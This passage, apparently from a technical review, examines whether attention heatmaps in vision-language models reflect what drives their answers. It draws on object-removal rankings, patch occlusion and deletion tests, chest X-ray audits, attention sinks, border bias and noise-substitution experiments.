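The three negative results are also not independent. Raw attention and AG-CAM both use the model's attention, and all three results come from the same photographs, masks, CSS scores and scoring rule, so a problem with any of these four could affect all three. For example, sorting one of the two rankings from lowest to highest by mistake would reverse every sign. There is no evidence of such an error, but an independent replication would rule it out, and Wen and colleagues have released code and data for CSS.

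### The same scoring rule with other maps

If taking the maximum inside a mask were enough to reverse a ranking, it should also do so for other kinds of map. Wen and colleagues provide a partial check because they tested two salient-object detectors, which mark the parts of a picture that stand out. The detectors' maps had positive average taus, between 0.23 and 0.38, whether they were scored with the maximum or the mean inside each mask.

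However, the detectors' taus measure agreement with human CSS, while the heatmaps' taus measure agreement with the VLM's own CSS. Detectors that mark what stands out to people have an advantage when the reference also comes from people. The two sets of taus would be easier to compare if the detectors had also been scored against the CSS of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct.

Wen, Skaza and colleagues extend the check to four models that predict where people look or what they find meaningful in a scene. Itti-Koch and GBVS use only simple visual features such as contrast and orientation. DeepMeaning predicts how meaningful people find small patches of an image, and DeepGaze IIE learned from recordings of eye movements. For all four, the maximum matched human rankings better than the mean. The table shows how often the best-performing versions picked the object whose removal most changed people's descriptions.

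| Method | Picked people's most important object |
|---|---|
| Descriptions from other people | 73% |
| Object removal with GPT-5.4 | 63% |
| Object removal with Ovis2 | 58% |
| DeepGaze IIE, maximum | 46% |
| DeepMeaning, maximum | 42% |
| GBVS, maximum | 39% |
| Random choice | about 25% |

The maximum inside a mask can therefore produce useful rankings. As with the detectors, though, the result does not cover the maximum over words.

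The two rows for object removal come from essentially the same procedure as CSS, and they show that a VLM's descriptions can reveal much of what matters to people. Part of the agreement may come from the shared procedure. GPT-5.4 and the human participants described the same edited pictures, and the same embedding model compared their sentences, so an editing flaw such as the floating bottles could raise an object's score for both. Ovis2 described copies made with MAT, so a shared editing flaw is less likely there.

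### How far the result extends

Wen and colleagues computed CSS for 19 models, but the heatmap comparison covers only one. The same comparison could be run on some of the others, such as Gemma 4 and InternVL3, because their weights can also be downloaded. Larger models and models with a different design may distribute their attention differently.

It also covers only one prompt, which includes an instruction to leave out objects that do not help to explain the scene. A model may need to process an object in order to leave it out, and this could raise the object's heatmap score without giving it much influence on the text. The correlations could be quite different for a question such as "What colour is the bird?", because the answer depends mainly on one object.

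Each photograph has only three to six scored objects, and its background has no score. The comparison therefore doesn't reward a map for ranking all the objects above the sky or a blank wall, or penalize it for placing its brightest spot there. Telling an object from its background may be easier than ranking several prominent objects. This could partly explain why raw attention was informative in DEX-AR's deletion test, which used ImageNet photographs with one labelled object each, but not in this comparison.

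An average can also hide large differences between photographs. A mean tau of −0.33 could come from a mild reversal in most photographs, or from a complete reversal in two thirds and perfect agreement in the rest. Wen and colleagues publish the distribution of taus for the agreement between models and people, but only the averages for the heatmaps. The distribution would help to explain the reversals if they were concentrated in certain scenes, such as those with many small objects.

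Finally, each correlation tests a map together with an unreported choice of layers and a single scoring rule. Using the maps they have already computed, Wen and colleagues could change the scoring rule by averaging over words instead of taking the maximum, or by leaving out words such as "the". If tau became positive, the scoring rule would be the main problem. If it stayed near −0.3, the maps would be a more likely source of the reversal.

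## Occlusion and deletion tests on other models

Wen and colleagues compared heatmaps with the effects of removing objects in one model, using photographs with only a few scored objects each. Other researchers have run related tests on more models by covering patches of the image instead of erasing objects. Their results conflict, partly because some tests measure whether a map ranks all the patches by their effect on the output, some whether its brightest patches matter more than others, and some whether its appearance predicts a correct answer.

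### Occlusion maps and deletion curves

In patch occlusion, an experimenter covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every patch produces a causal map with the same grid as the heatmap. For a yes-or-no question, the output can be the margin m, the amount by which the model prefers its answer to the alternative. The effect of the patch in row r and column c is then

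δ(r, c) = m(original) − m(patch covered)

A positive value means that covering the patch weakened the answer. A 16 by 16 grid takes 256 runs of the model for each question.

A deletion curve shows the effect of covering more and more patches. The experimenter starts with the patches that the heatmap ranks highest and plots the model's confidence against the share of the image covered. An insertion curve starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the highest-ranked patches first. The score for each test is the area under its curve:

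Deletion = ∫₀¹ f(I without I_k) dk

Insertion = ∫₀¹ f(I_k alone) dk

Here f is the model's confidence in its answer, I is the image and I_k is the share k of its patches that the map ranks highest. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table shows an example in which a map ranks an image's four regions in the order A, B, C, D.

| Share of regions covered or uncovered | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | Area |
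|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when covering A first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Confidence when uncovering A first | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Uncovering the highest-ranked regions first produces the same partial images as covering the lowest-ranked regions first, but in reverse order. The insertion score therefore equals the deletion score for the reversed ranking. If the insertion score is lower than the ordinary deletion score, the map's ranking is worse than its reverse.

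The results also depend on what replaces the covered patches. In an X-ray, healthy lungs look dark, and a pale area, or opacity, can indicate disease. A grey square over a lung could therefore change the model's answer by looking like disease rather than by hiding real evidence. Blurring a patch roughly preserves its brightness, but may also preserve some of the information the experimenter wanted to remove.

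A drop in accuracy after covering the highlighted patches is hard to interpret without a control that covers the same number of random patches. The random patches should ideally also form similar shapes, because a solid block can hide a whole object that scattered patches would leave partly visible. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing without Looking* that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowered VLMs' performance only slightly on a widely used hallucination benchmark. On questions like those in the benchmark, even a perfect map may produce a nearly flat deletion curve.

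### An audit of chest X-ray models

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attention with patch occlusion in VLMs that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They tested the original MedGemma-4B and two versions fine-tuned to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. Fine-tuning changed five layers in one version and all 34 in the other. They also tested the medical model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists have drawn boxes around findings.

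The comparison used 474 images for MedGemma and 637 for the other two models. The table gives Spearman's rho between the raw attention and occlusion effect maps, which measures how similarly they rank the patches. It also gives the share of each map that fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

| Model | Rho | 95% confidence interval | Attention in the boxes | Occlusion effect in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
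| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The negative correlations in the X-ray test are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak, and closer to no relationship than to a reversed one. If the values were normally distributed, the original MedGemma's rho would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about −0.07, because tau is about two-thirds of rho when correlations are weak. With that tau, 47 percent of pairs of patches would be in the same order on both maps. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, raw attention put only a third of object pairs in the right order.

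Attention weights cannot be negative, so comparing them with signed effects might seem unfair. If covering three patches changes the margin by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, the signed ranking puts the third patch last, although it affects the margin more than the second does. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also compared the maps with the size of each effect, ignoring its sign. Raw attention and several other methods did worse on this comparison than on the signed one.

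| Method | Rho with effect size, original MedGemma | Range over the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.263 to −0.202 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.257 to −0.178 |
| Gradient × attention | −0.243 | −0.258 to −0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.281 to −0.208 |
| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | −0.059 to +0.052 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 to +0.010 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Winsor-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. RISE runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and gives high scores to regions that tend to be visible when the model is confident.

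Integrated gradients does not use attention weights as its scores, yet its correlations with the occlusion map were as negative as those of raw attention. The cause may therefore be something these maps have in common, or a bias in the occlusion map itself. The fill colour could cause such a bias, since the main tests used mid-grey, but Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation with any fill they tried.

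RISE also measures importance by hiding parts of the image, so its near-zero correlation with patch occlusion is surprising. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute it to the models barely responding to random masks, which made RISE's maps almost uniform. This suggests that removal methods can give different results when the model depends only weakly on the image.

On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, a second dataset of annotated X-rays, the correlations between attention and occlusion were slightly positive instead of negative, ranging from +0.053 to +0.061 across the three versions of MedGemma. Attention was a poor guide to the ranking of patches in MedGemma on both datasets, but the ranking was slightly reversed only on the first.

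### When a positive correlation is misleading

LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation on PadChest, but its answers hardly depended on the X-ray. In 99.1 percent of cases, it gave the same answer when it received only the text of the question.

Rank correlations don't measure the size of the effects. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and covering them lowers the margin by 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. Rho is 1, although none of the patches has any practical influence. In another model with the same weights, covering the patches might lower the margin by 2.0, 3.0 and 0.5. Rho would be only 0.5, even though the two patches with the most attention would strongly affect the answer.

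Sadanandan and Behzadan count an attention map as faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the patches whose occlusion changes the answer. None of the VLMs whose attention they tested met both conditions.

Overlap with the radiologists' boxes can be misleading too. About a fifth of Qwen3-VL's attention fell inside the boxes, but only 3 percent of its occlusion effect did. A radiologist would probably find the attention map more convincing than the occlusion map, even though the occlusion map measures changes in the model's output. Both maps were coarse because Qwen3-VL's grid had only 8 by 8 cells.

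To check that a good map could pass their tests, Sadanandan and Behzadan also applied some of the tests to Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. Both classifiers' maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. The researchers concluded from this that the tests work and that the VLMs' heatmaps are at fault.

The classifiers are a weaker control than this conclusion suggests. DenseNet's Grad-CAM placed 20.9 percent of its total brightness inside the outlines, while the best VLM map placed 21.4 percent there. In an insertion test, DenseNet's map scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random ranking. The paper describes the VLM maps' differences from random as uniformly small, at most 0.024, but DenseNet's gain was also only 0.024. The paper gives no occlusion correlation for the classifiers, so the controls do not show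 what rho a faithful map would get.

The evidence on whether heatmaps locate findings is also mixed. On PadChest, the original MedGemma's attention covered the radiologists' boxes less than it covered boxes placed elsewhere in the image. On the outlined images, gradient × attention in the fully tuned version did significantly better than shuffled maps on at least one measure for eight of ten findings. VLM heatmaps can therefore contain some information about where a finding is, even when they poorly predict the effect of covering patches.

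Occlusion can test whether a VLM's answer depends on the correct region even when no attention map is available. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, does not expose the necessary attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared covering the radiologists' box with covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than covering the random region when they used a grey fill, and by 0.692 more when they used a blur. Because the effect persisted with a blur, it is unlikely to have arisen from the covered patch looking like an opacity. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero.

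### Questions with a verified region

A heatmap can be right even if it overlaps little with a radiologist's box, because the model may have used something outside the box. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* by keeping only questions for which they could show that the box mattered.

The study tested six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families with questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in the image?" It kept a question if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor called RadEdit removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when RadEdit altered the area outside the box. Across the six models, this left 1,880 questions with direct answers and 2,060 for which the model reasoned in writing first.

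Xiong and colleagues then turned each heatmap into boxes and compared them with the verified region. Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the boxes and the verified region divided by the total area they cover. The table also gives precision, the share of the predicted area that lies inside the verified region. Both are percentages for direct answers on three datasets, with IoU listed first.

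| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 16 / 48 | 7 / 11 | 14 / 31 |
| Attention rollout | 3 / 13 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39 / 39 | 8 / 8 | 23 / 23 |
| Grad-CAM | 34 / 45 | 9 / 12 | 20 / 26 |
| Patch occlusion | 22 / 60 | 14 / 22 | 21 / 44 |
| MedFocus | 54 / 65 | 15 / 16 | 33 / 41 |

The boxes from gradient-weighted attention contained nearly all of every verified region, so they must have covered most of the image. Its apparently good scores are therefore close to those of a method that draws a box around the whole X-ray. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, none of the 11 existing methods had a higher IoU than this whole-image box.

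Randomly placed boxes would, on average, have roughly the same precision as a box around the whole image, which was about 39, 8 and 23 percent on the three datasets. The attention-head maps pointed towards the evidence more often than chance, with precisions of 48, 11 and 31 percent, but a map that simply favoured the middle of the X-ray might do so too. Patch occlusion was more precise than the attention-head maps, and rollout was well below chance.

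The low IoU scores are partly due to how Xiong and colleagues converted the maps into boxes. When they used 144 other questions to choose a separate brightness threshold for each method and model, the average IoU rose from 14 to 25 percent for attention heads and from 20 to 26 percent for patch occlusion. But these scores are still no better than those of very large boxes. In another of their experiments, boxes that contained 99.8 percent of the verified area had an IoU of 28 percent.

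IoU can also be low for a map that correctly highlights only part of the box. Editing the whole box changed the answer, which shows that the box contains necessary evidence but not that every part of it matters. If the model relied on one edge of the heart, a map that highlighted only that edge would have high precision and low IoU. Patch occlusion shows this pattern on ImaGenome, with a precision of 60 percent and an IoU of 22.

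MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, divides the X-ray into 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the heart, and blacks out the box around each region and some combinations of regions. It then selects the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original text. Covering the selected region lowered that probability far more than covering a separate region of the same size.

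The comparison favours MedFocus in two ways. The test includes only questions where changing a region changed the answer, and MedFocus works by changing regions. MedFocus also takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it has its largest lead. Its score also depended on what replaced the region, with an average IoU of 38 percent for black boxes and 32 percent for replacements generated by RadEdit.

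The filter also discards most of the data. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3 percent of questions passed all the checks. So the results describe heatmaps in the unusual cases where the model was correct and was shown to depend on the marked region. Even in these cases, the existing heatmaps outlined the region poorly.

### When the text already gives away the answer

The audits above remove parts of the image but leave the question unchanged. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that this can give a perfect map the worst possible deletion score. If a model is certain of the answer from the question alone, its confidence stays at 1 however much of the image the experimenter covers. The insertion score is then also 1 for every map, including a random one.

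Their alternative, Synergistic Faithfulness, removes image patches and words both separately and together. The explanation method has to rank the words of the question as well as the patches. At each step k of the deletion test, the score is

syn(k) = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

Suppose the confidence is 0.9 with everything present, 0.3 without the top patches, 0.2 without the top words and 0.1 without either. The score is 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.5, which is high because the model depends on the patches and the words together. Ky and colleagues average the area under this curve with the area from a matching insertion test.

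The tests compared eight methods and a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a small InternVL model, using questions from three benchmarks. The table also includes a test that covers only the image, on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present. That test's score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so a negative score means the map's ranking of image regions did worse than the same ranking reversed.

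| Method | Synergistic Faithfulness, all data | Image only, LLaVA-1.5 | Image only, InternVL | Image only, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.013 | 0.033 | −0.001 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.211 | 0.002 |
| Gradient × rollout | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.018 | −0.003 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.001 | −0.013 | 0.000 |
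| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | −0.108 | −0.044 | 0.002 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | −0.133 | −0.062 | 0.007 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.081 | −0.076 | −0.033 | 0.002 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0.003 | −0.004 | −0.002 |

The three top-ranked methods adapt techniques for following information through transformers. One of them, AttnLRP, works backwards from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer, including the attention and MLP layers. LLaVA-CAM and the Token Activation Map, both designed specifically for VLMs, were only slightly better than random. Ky and colleagues suggest that these newer methods behave too much like object detectors, highlighting whatever stands out in the image whether or not the model combined it with the question.

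This is evidence for some methods that use attention, but not for raw attention maps, which Ky and colleagues did not test. The differences are also small. After adjusting for the model, dataset and question, AttnLRP's advantage over random was 0.029, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Thousands of questions were enough to establish that the methods differ on average, but the ranking is little help in deciding which map to trust for a particular image.

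Synergistic Faithfulness is also narrower than its name suggests, because it rewards finding evidence that works only in combination and can penalise finding evidence that the image and the text each supply on their own. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9, stays there when either the top patches or the top words are removed, and falls to 0.1 when both are removed. A method that correctly identifies both scores 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.8, while one that picks irrelevant patches and words, whose removal changes nothing, scores 0.

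The image-only results are easier to compare with the other tests. Grad-CAM's ranking was worse than its reverse on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, which resembles its negative correlation with object removal in Wen and colleagues' study. Rollout did well on the same two models, although it was one of the worst methods on chest X-rays. On Qwen2.5-VL, no method's ranking made any real difference. A method's faithfulness evidently varies a good deal with the model and the task.

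### Evidence that attended regions matter

A map can fail a ranking test and still identify the most important region. Suppose an image has ten patches, and a map ranks the most important one first but the other nine in reverse order. Rho is −0.45, yet covering the map's top patch has a larger effect than covering any other. If only a few of the 256 patches in an X-ray have a large effect, the order of the unimportant ones largely determines the correlation. Negative correlations are therefore compatible with experiments in which covering the most attended patches lowers accuracy.

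*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that masking image patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, and on this basis describes attention as causally necessary. The paper includes random controls for disabling neurons inside the models but reports none for masking patches.

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, did include random masking. They added a small trained module, the visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model writes a question, the grounder uses attention to extract information relevant to it from the image, and the model continues reasoning with that information. On V* Bench, which tests fine visual details and spatial relations, the researchers covered the regions that the grounder attended to most.

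| Condition | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 83.8% | |
| Random regions covered | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Most attended regions covered | 36.5% | −47.3 |

This is the clearest evidence for an attention map among these tests, because covering the attended regions did nearly eight times as much damage as covering the same number of random ones. However, the map shows the attention of the added module, not the weights inside the language model that raw attention maps usually show. Zhu and colleagues also trained the grounder to match the attention map of a separate vision-language model by rewarding it for doing so, which may have made the grounder good at finding the object in question.

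A method may pass this test just by finding the object the question asks about. Covering a small sign will make a question about its colour hard to answer, whichever method located the sign. Zhu and colleagues could check this by covering the regions that the separate model highlights. If this harmed the VLM's answers by a similar amount, the result would show that the grounder locates relevant objects well, but not that its map contains information about how this VLM reached its answer.

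Hutchinson and colleagues report that a deletion test supports their raw attention maps of charts. Charts may be an easy case, since they contain a lot of blank space and a map that highlights bars and labels should easily beat a random one on deletion. Ranking the bars by their effect on the answer is a harder test. Raw attention may have succeeded in the DEX-AR deletion test for a similar reason.

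### Whether attention predicts a correct answer

Whether a region influenced an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is correct, because a region can cause a wrong answer and a model can produce a correct one by chance without using the relevant region.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* used its VLM Reliability Probe to test whether sharply focused attention goes with correct answers. It measured how widely attention spread over the image and how many separate bright areas the attention formed. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for the number of bright areas, both statistically indistinguishable from zero.

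More elaborate uses of attention helped only somewhat. A classifier given 11 summary features of the attention maps predicted whether answers were correct with 52 to 55 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A neural network given the full maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 did better, with an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier given the model's internal vectors from a single layer reached 0.956. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person could not see it by looking at how sharp the maps are.

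The companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, gives examples of focused attention with a wrong answer and scattered attention with a correct one. When PaliGemma was asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, its attention was concentrated in a single area on the dog, but it wrongly answered "No". The dog had a red collar. In an informal review of LLaVA-1.5's answers, attention was sharply focused on the relevant object in about 15 percent of the failures. It was scattered in about 22 percent of the correct answers, often for questions such as "Is this a rainy day?", where the evidence is spread over the whole picture.

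*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) similarly reports that the deeper layers of VLMs often focus on the region that contains the evidence even when the model answers incorrectly. Highlighting those regions in the input made the models' answers more accurate without further training. In those cases, the attention maps marked useful evidence that the models did not use properly on their own.

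## Why attention falls on regions that have little effect

VLMs also give large attention weights to regions that are unrelated to the question and contribute very little to the answer. This is partly because softmax makes each head's attention weights over the sequence sum to one, even if the sequence contains nothing the head can use.

### What an attention sink does

Suppose a head responds to written words, and the image contains none. If 768 image tokens and 20 text tokens all get the same matching score, each receives a weight of 1/788. The head then adds the average of all their value vectors to the residual stream, which may interfere with what other heads have added there.

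Now suppose one token has a matching score of 10 and the others have 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026, that token receives 97 percent of the weight. If its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation. In language models, such a token, called an attention sink, is typically the first token of the text or a punctuation mark. A raw attention map leaves out text tokens, so it would not show these sinks, but image tokens can become sinks too.

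### Sinks among the image tokens

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that the same few image tokens were bright in LLaVA-1.5's attention maps whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The vectors of these tokens had extremely large values in a few components. The token that marks the start of the text, a well-known sink, had large values in the same components. To identify sinks, they calculate

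φ(x) = max_{d in D} |x[d]| / RMS(x)

where x is a token's vector, D is the set of these components and RMS(x) is the root mean square of all the components. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, D contains components 1,415 and 2,533. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20.

When Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from reading the image sinks, the model's performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered performance significantly. When multiplied by their attention weights, the sinks' value vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens. Most of the sinks lay on background with little information.

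The weight on a sink can still serve a purpose. Kang and colleagues moved part of it to other image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs, rose from 31.1 to 33.7 when they did this only in heads chosen for their focus on the image. The model could not generate answers when they did it in all heads at once. A likely reason is that many heads rely on sinks to absorb weight that has no use elsewhere, and moving it to tokens with ordinary value vectors adds too much irrelevant information to the residual stream.

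### Attention borrowed from the text

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an image token become a sink. They tested ten VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma 4 and Pixtral families on V* Bench, which provides a box around the object each question asks about. They call an image token a sink if it lies outside this box and receives at least 100 times the average attention per image token.

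In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24 and 81 percent of the image's attention in the layer where they were strongest. Qwen3-VL-4B, the size that Wen and colleagues used for their heatmaps, had about five sinks per image, which together received 73 percent. The language model seems to affect this share more than the vision encoder does. Sinks received 2 percent of the image's attention in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same encoder but a different language model.

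An image token will attract the same queries as the text sink if its key points in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a cosine similarity:

c_j = cos(k_j − k̄, k_s − k̄)

Here k_j is the key of image token j, k_s is the key of the text sink and k̄ is the average image key. Subtracting the average removes what the image keys share. This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. The size of a token's vector, which is closer to the measure in *See What You Are Told*, worked in the Qwen3-VL models but not in Gemma 4.

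They then edited the keys to test whether the direction causes the attention. Removing the direction from the sinks' keys in one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered the sinks' share of the image's attention from 75 percent to zero, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 74 percent. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share from nearly zero to 95 percent.

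Zhang and colleagues clean a whole map by editing every layer. They select image tokens with a cosine above 0.5 and set the component of their keys along the text sink's direction to the image's median. They leave queries and values unchanged, so the tokens keep their content. The table shows the results for the seven models with strong sinks. The second column gives the size of the sinks' contribution relative to the attention output. This can exceed 100 percent because other tokens' contributions may partly cancel the sinks' contribution.

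| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Size of sinks' contribution | Most attended token on the target, before and after | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 0%, 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 0%, 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 0%, 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 0%, 16% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | 1%, 0% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | 0%, 0% | 96% |
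| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | 0%, 0% | 78% |

In the first four models, most of the attention removed from the image sinks went to the text sink, whose share in Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 54 to 68 percent. The object in the question gained no attention, and became the brightest place on many maps only because the image sinks were no longer brighter. In these models, the image sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens, which explains why the sinks contributed little despite receiving so much attention.

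Gemma 4 is different because most of its layers use a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of the tokens before it. The question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, so image tokens serve as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image enough for the text before it to fit inside the window, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60 percent to 14–19 percent. Gemma 4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output more. Whether a bright spot on blank background affects the output therefore depends on the model.

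Deleting the brightest spots from a finished heatmap is a poor substitute for editing the keys. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most attended token was on the target in 17 percent of images after blanking every token above the 100-times threshold, compared with 39 percent after editing the keys over the same layers. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, 85 percent of the tokens above the threshold were on the target, so blanking them removed the correct region from the map.

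How much sinks distort a map also depends on which layers it uses. In Qwen3-VL-4B's best layer, the most attended image token was on the target in 82 percent of images without any editing, but in the layer with the strongest sinks it was never on the target. A sink in that layer received, on average, 1,049 times its equal share of attention. Even if it received none in the other 35 layers, it would still have 29 times its equal share after averaging over all 36. Sinks could therefore have affected Wen and colleagues' maps strongly or hardly at all, depending on which layers the maps used.

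The two papers on sinks report different results on whether sinks reduce the model's accuracy as well as make the attention map misleading. Kang and colleagues report better scores on every benchmark after moving attention from the sinks to the rest of the image, although many of the gains are small. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar change on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, attention to the target doubled or tripled, but accuracy stayed the same.

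### Concentration along the border

Berger and colleagues found that attention also favours the edges of the image. They ran four VLMs on 1,800 pairs of images and questions, recorded attention in every layer and head, and calculated the enrichment of a set of patches S:

En(S) = (share of image attention on S) / (share of image patches in S)

An enrichment of 1 means that a set of cells receives a share of the attention equal to its share of the image. In InternVL3.5-8B's 16 by 16 grid, 60 of the 256 cells, or 23 percent, lie on the border. Their enrichment is 1.18, so they receive about 28 percent of the attention. The table compares the border with the rest of the image. The bottom row gives the enrichment for boxes that people drew around the regions they considered important for answering the questions.

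| | Border | Rest of the image | Most enriched cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | Top left corner, 6.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | Bottom left corner, 2.29 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | Top right corner, 7.79 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | Top right corner, 3.86 |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | Away from the border, 1.87 |

The bias towards the border as a whole is moderate, but it is stronger at the corners, and a single corner cell may be enough to give an object a high maximum.

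Berger and colleagues found that attention goes to border regions, where people rarely find evidence, but they did not remove those regions, so their results don't show that the border has no effect on the output. They also trained a model to attend to a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image. Its average score over 25 benchmarks was 63.4, compared with 63.5 for the same training without a reward for attention. Moving attention towards the centre evidently does not improve answers by itself.

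Sinks probably account for some, but not all, of the attention on the image border. After Zhang and colleagues cleaned their maps, the most attended token in the late layers of every model still fell on the outermost rows and columns several times more often than chance. In the middle Qwen3-VL layers that they used to find objects, it fell there no more often than chance.

### Replacing attention with noise

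If the exact attention weights in a head are necessary, replacing them should make the model worse. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced the scores in selected heads and layers with the attention map from the vision encoder's last layer, a score for each patch based on its edges and variation in brightness, or random Gaussian noise. Each substitute was the same across all the selected heads and layers.

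The next table gives accuracy on VMCBench, which combines questions from 20 datasets, when noise replaces the scores. The selected heads make up 30 percent of the heads in each affected layer of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, and 60 percent in LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Affected layers | Original | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 74.3% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
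| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 48.7% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 66.8% | 67.8% | 30.1% |

Noise in the selected heads did not lower scores on this benchmark, and the other two substitutes gave similar results. On six further benchmarks, noise usually left scores about the same or slightly higher. The gains are weaker evidence than the lack of a drop, because Xi and colleagues chose the heads and layers by comparing results on VMCBench, and the best of several settings tends to look good partly by chance.

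In other settings, noise did a lot of damage. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 36.3 percent when added to layers 2 to 7, and cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by more than half when added to all the heads in the last seven layers. The experiments therefore show that these models can do without the learned attention pattern in some heads while the rest of the model works normally, but not that attention as a whole is unnecessary.

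These results also do not show that the selected heads contribute nothing. A head with random attention weights still passes on a random mixture of value vectors, which may contain enough general information about the image for the model to answer correctly. Heads may also carry the same information. If two heads both take information from a street sign, replacing the attention pattern in either one may leave the answer unchanged, although replacing both would change it. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, and Xi and colleagues do not report how many answers changed.

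These experiments left the image intact, so they cannot show which regions the model needed. They do cast doubt on heatmaps that average over every head. If replacing a head's attention pattern with noise does not lower accuracy, that pattern is a poor guide to what the answer depended on. The average still gives it the same weight as the pattern of a head the model needs.

### Whether sinks could reverse the ranking of objects

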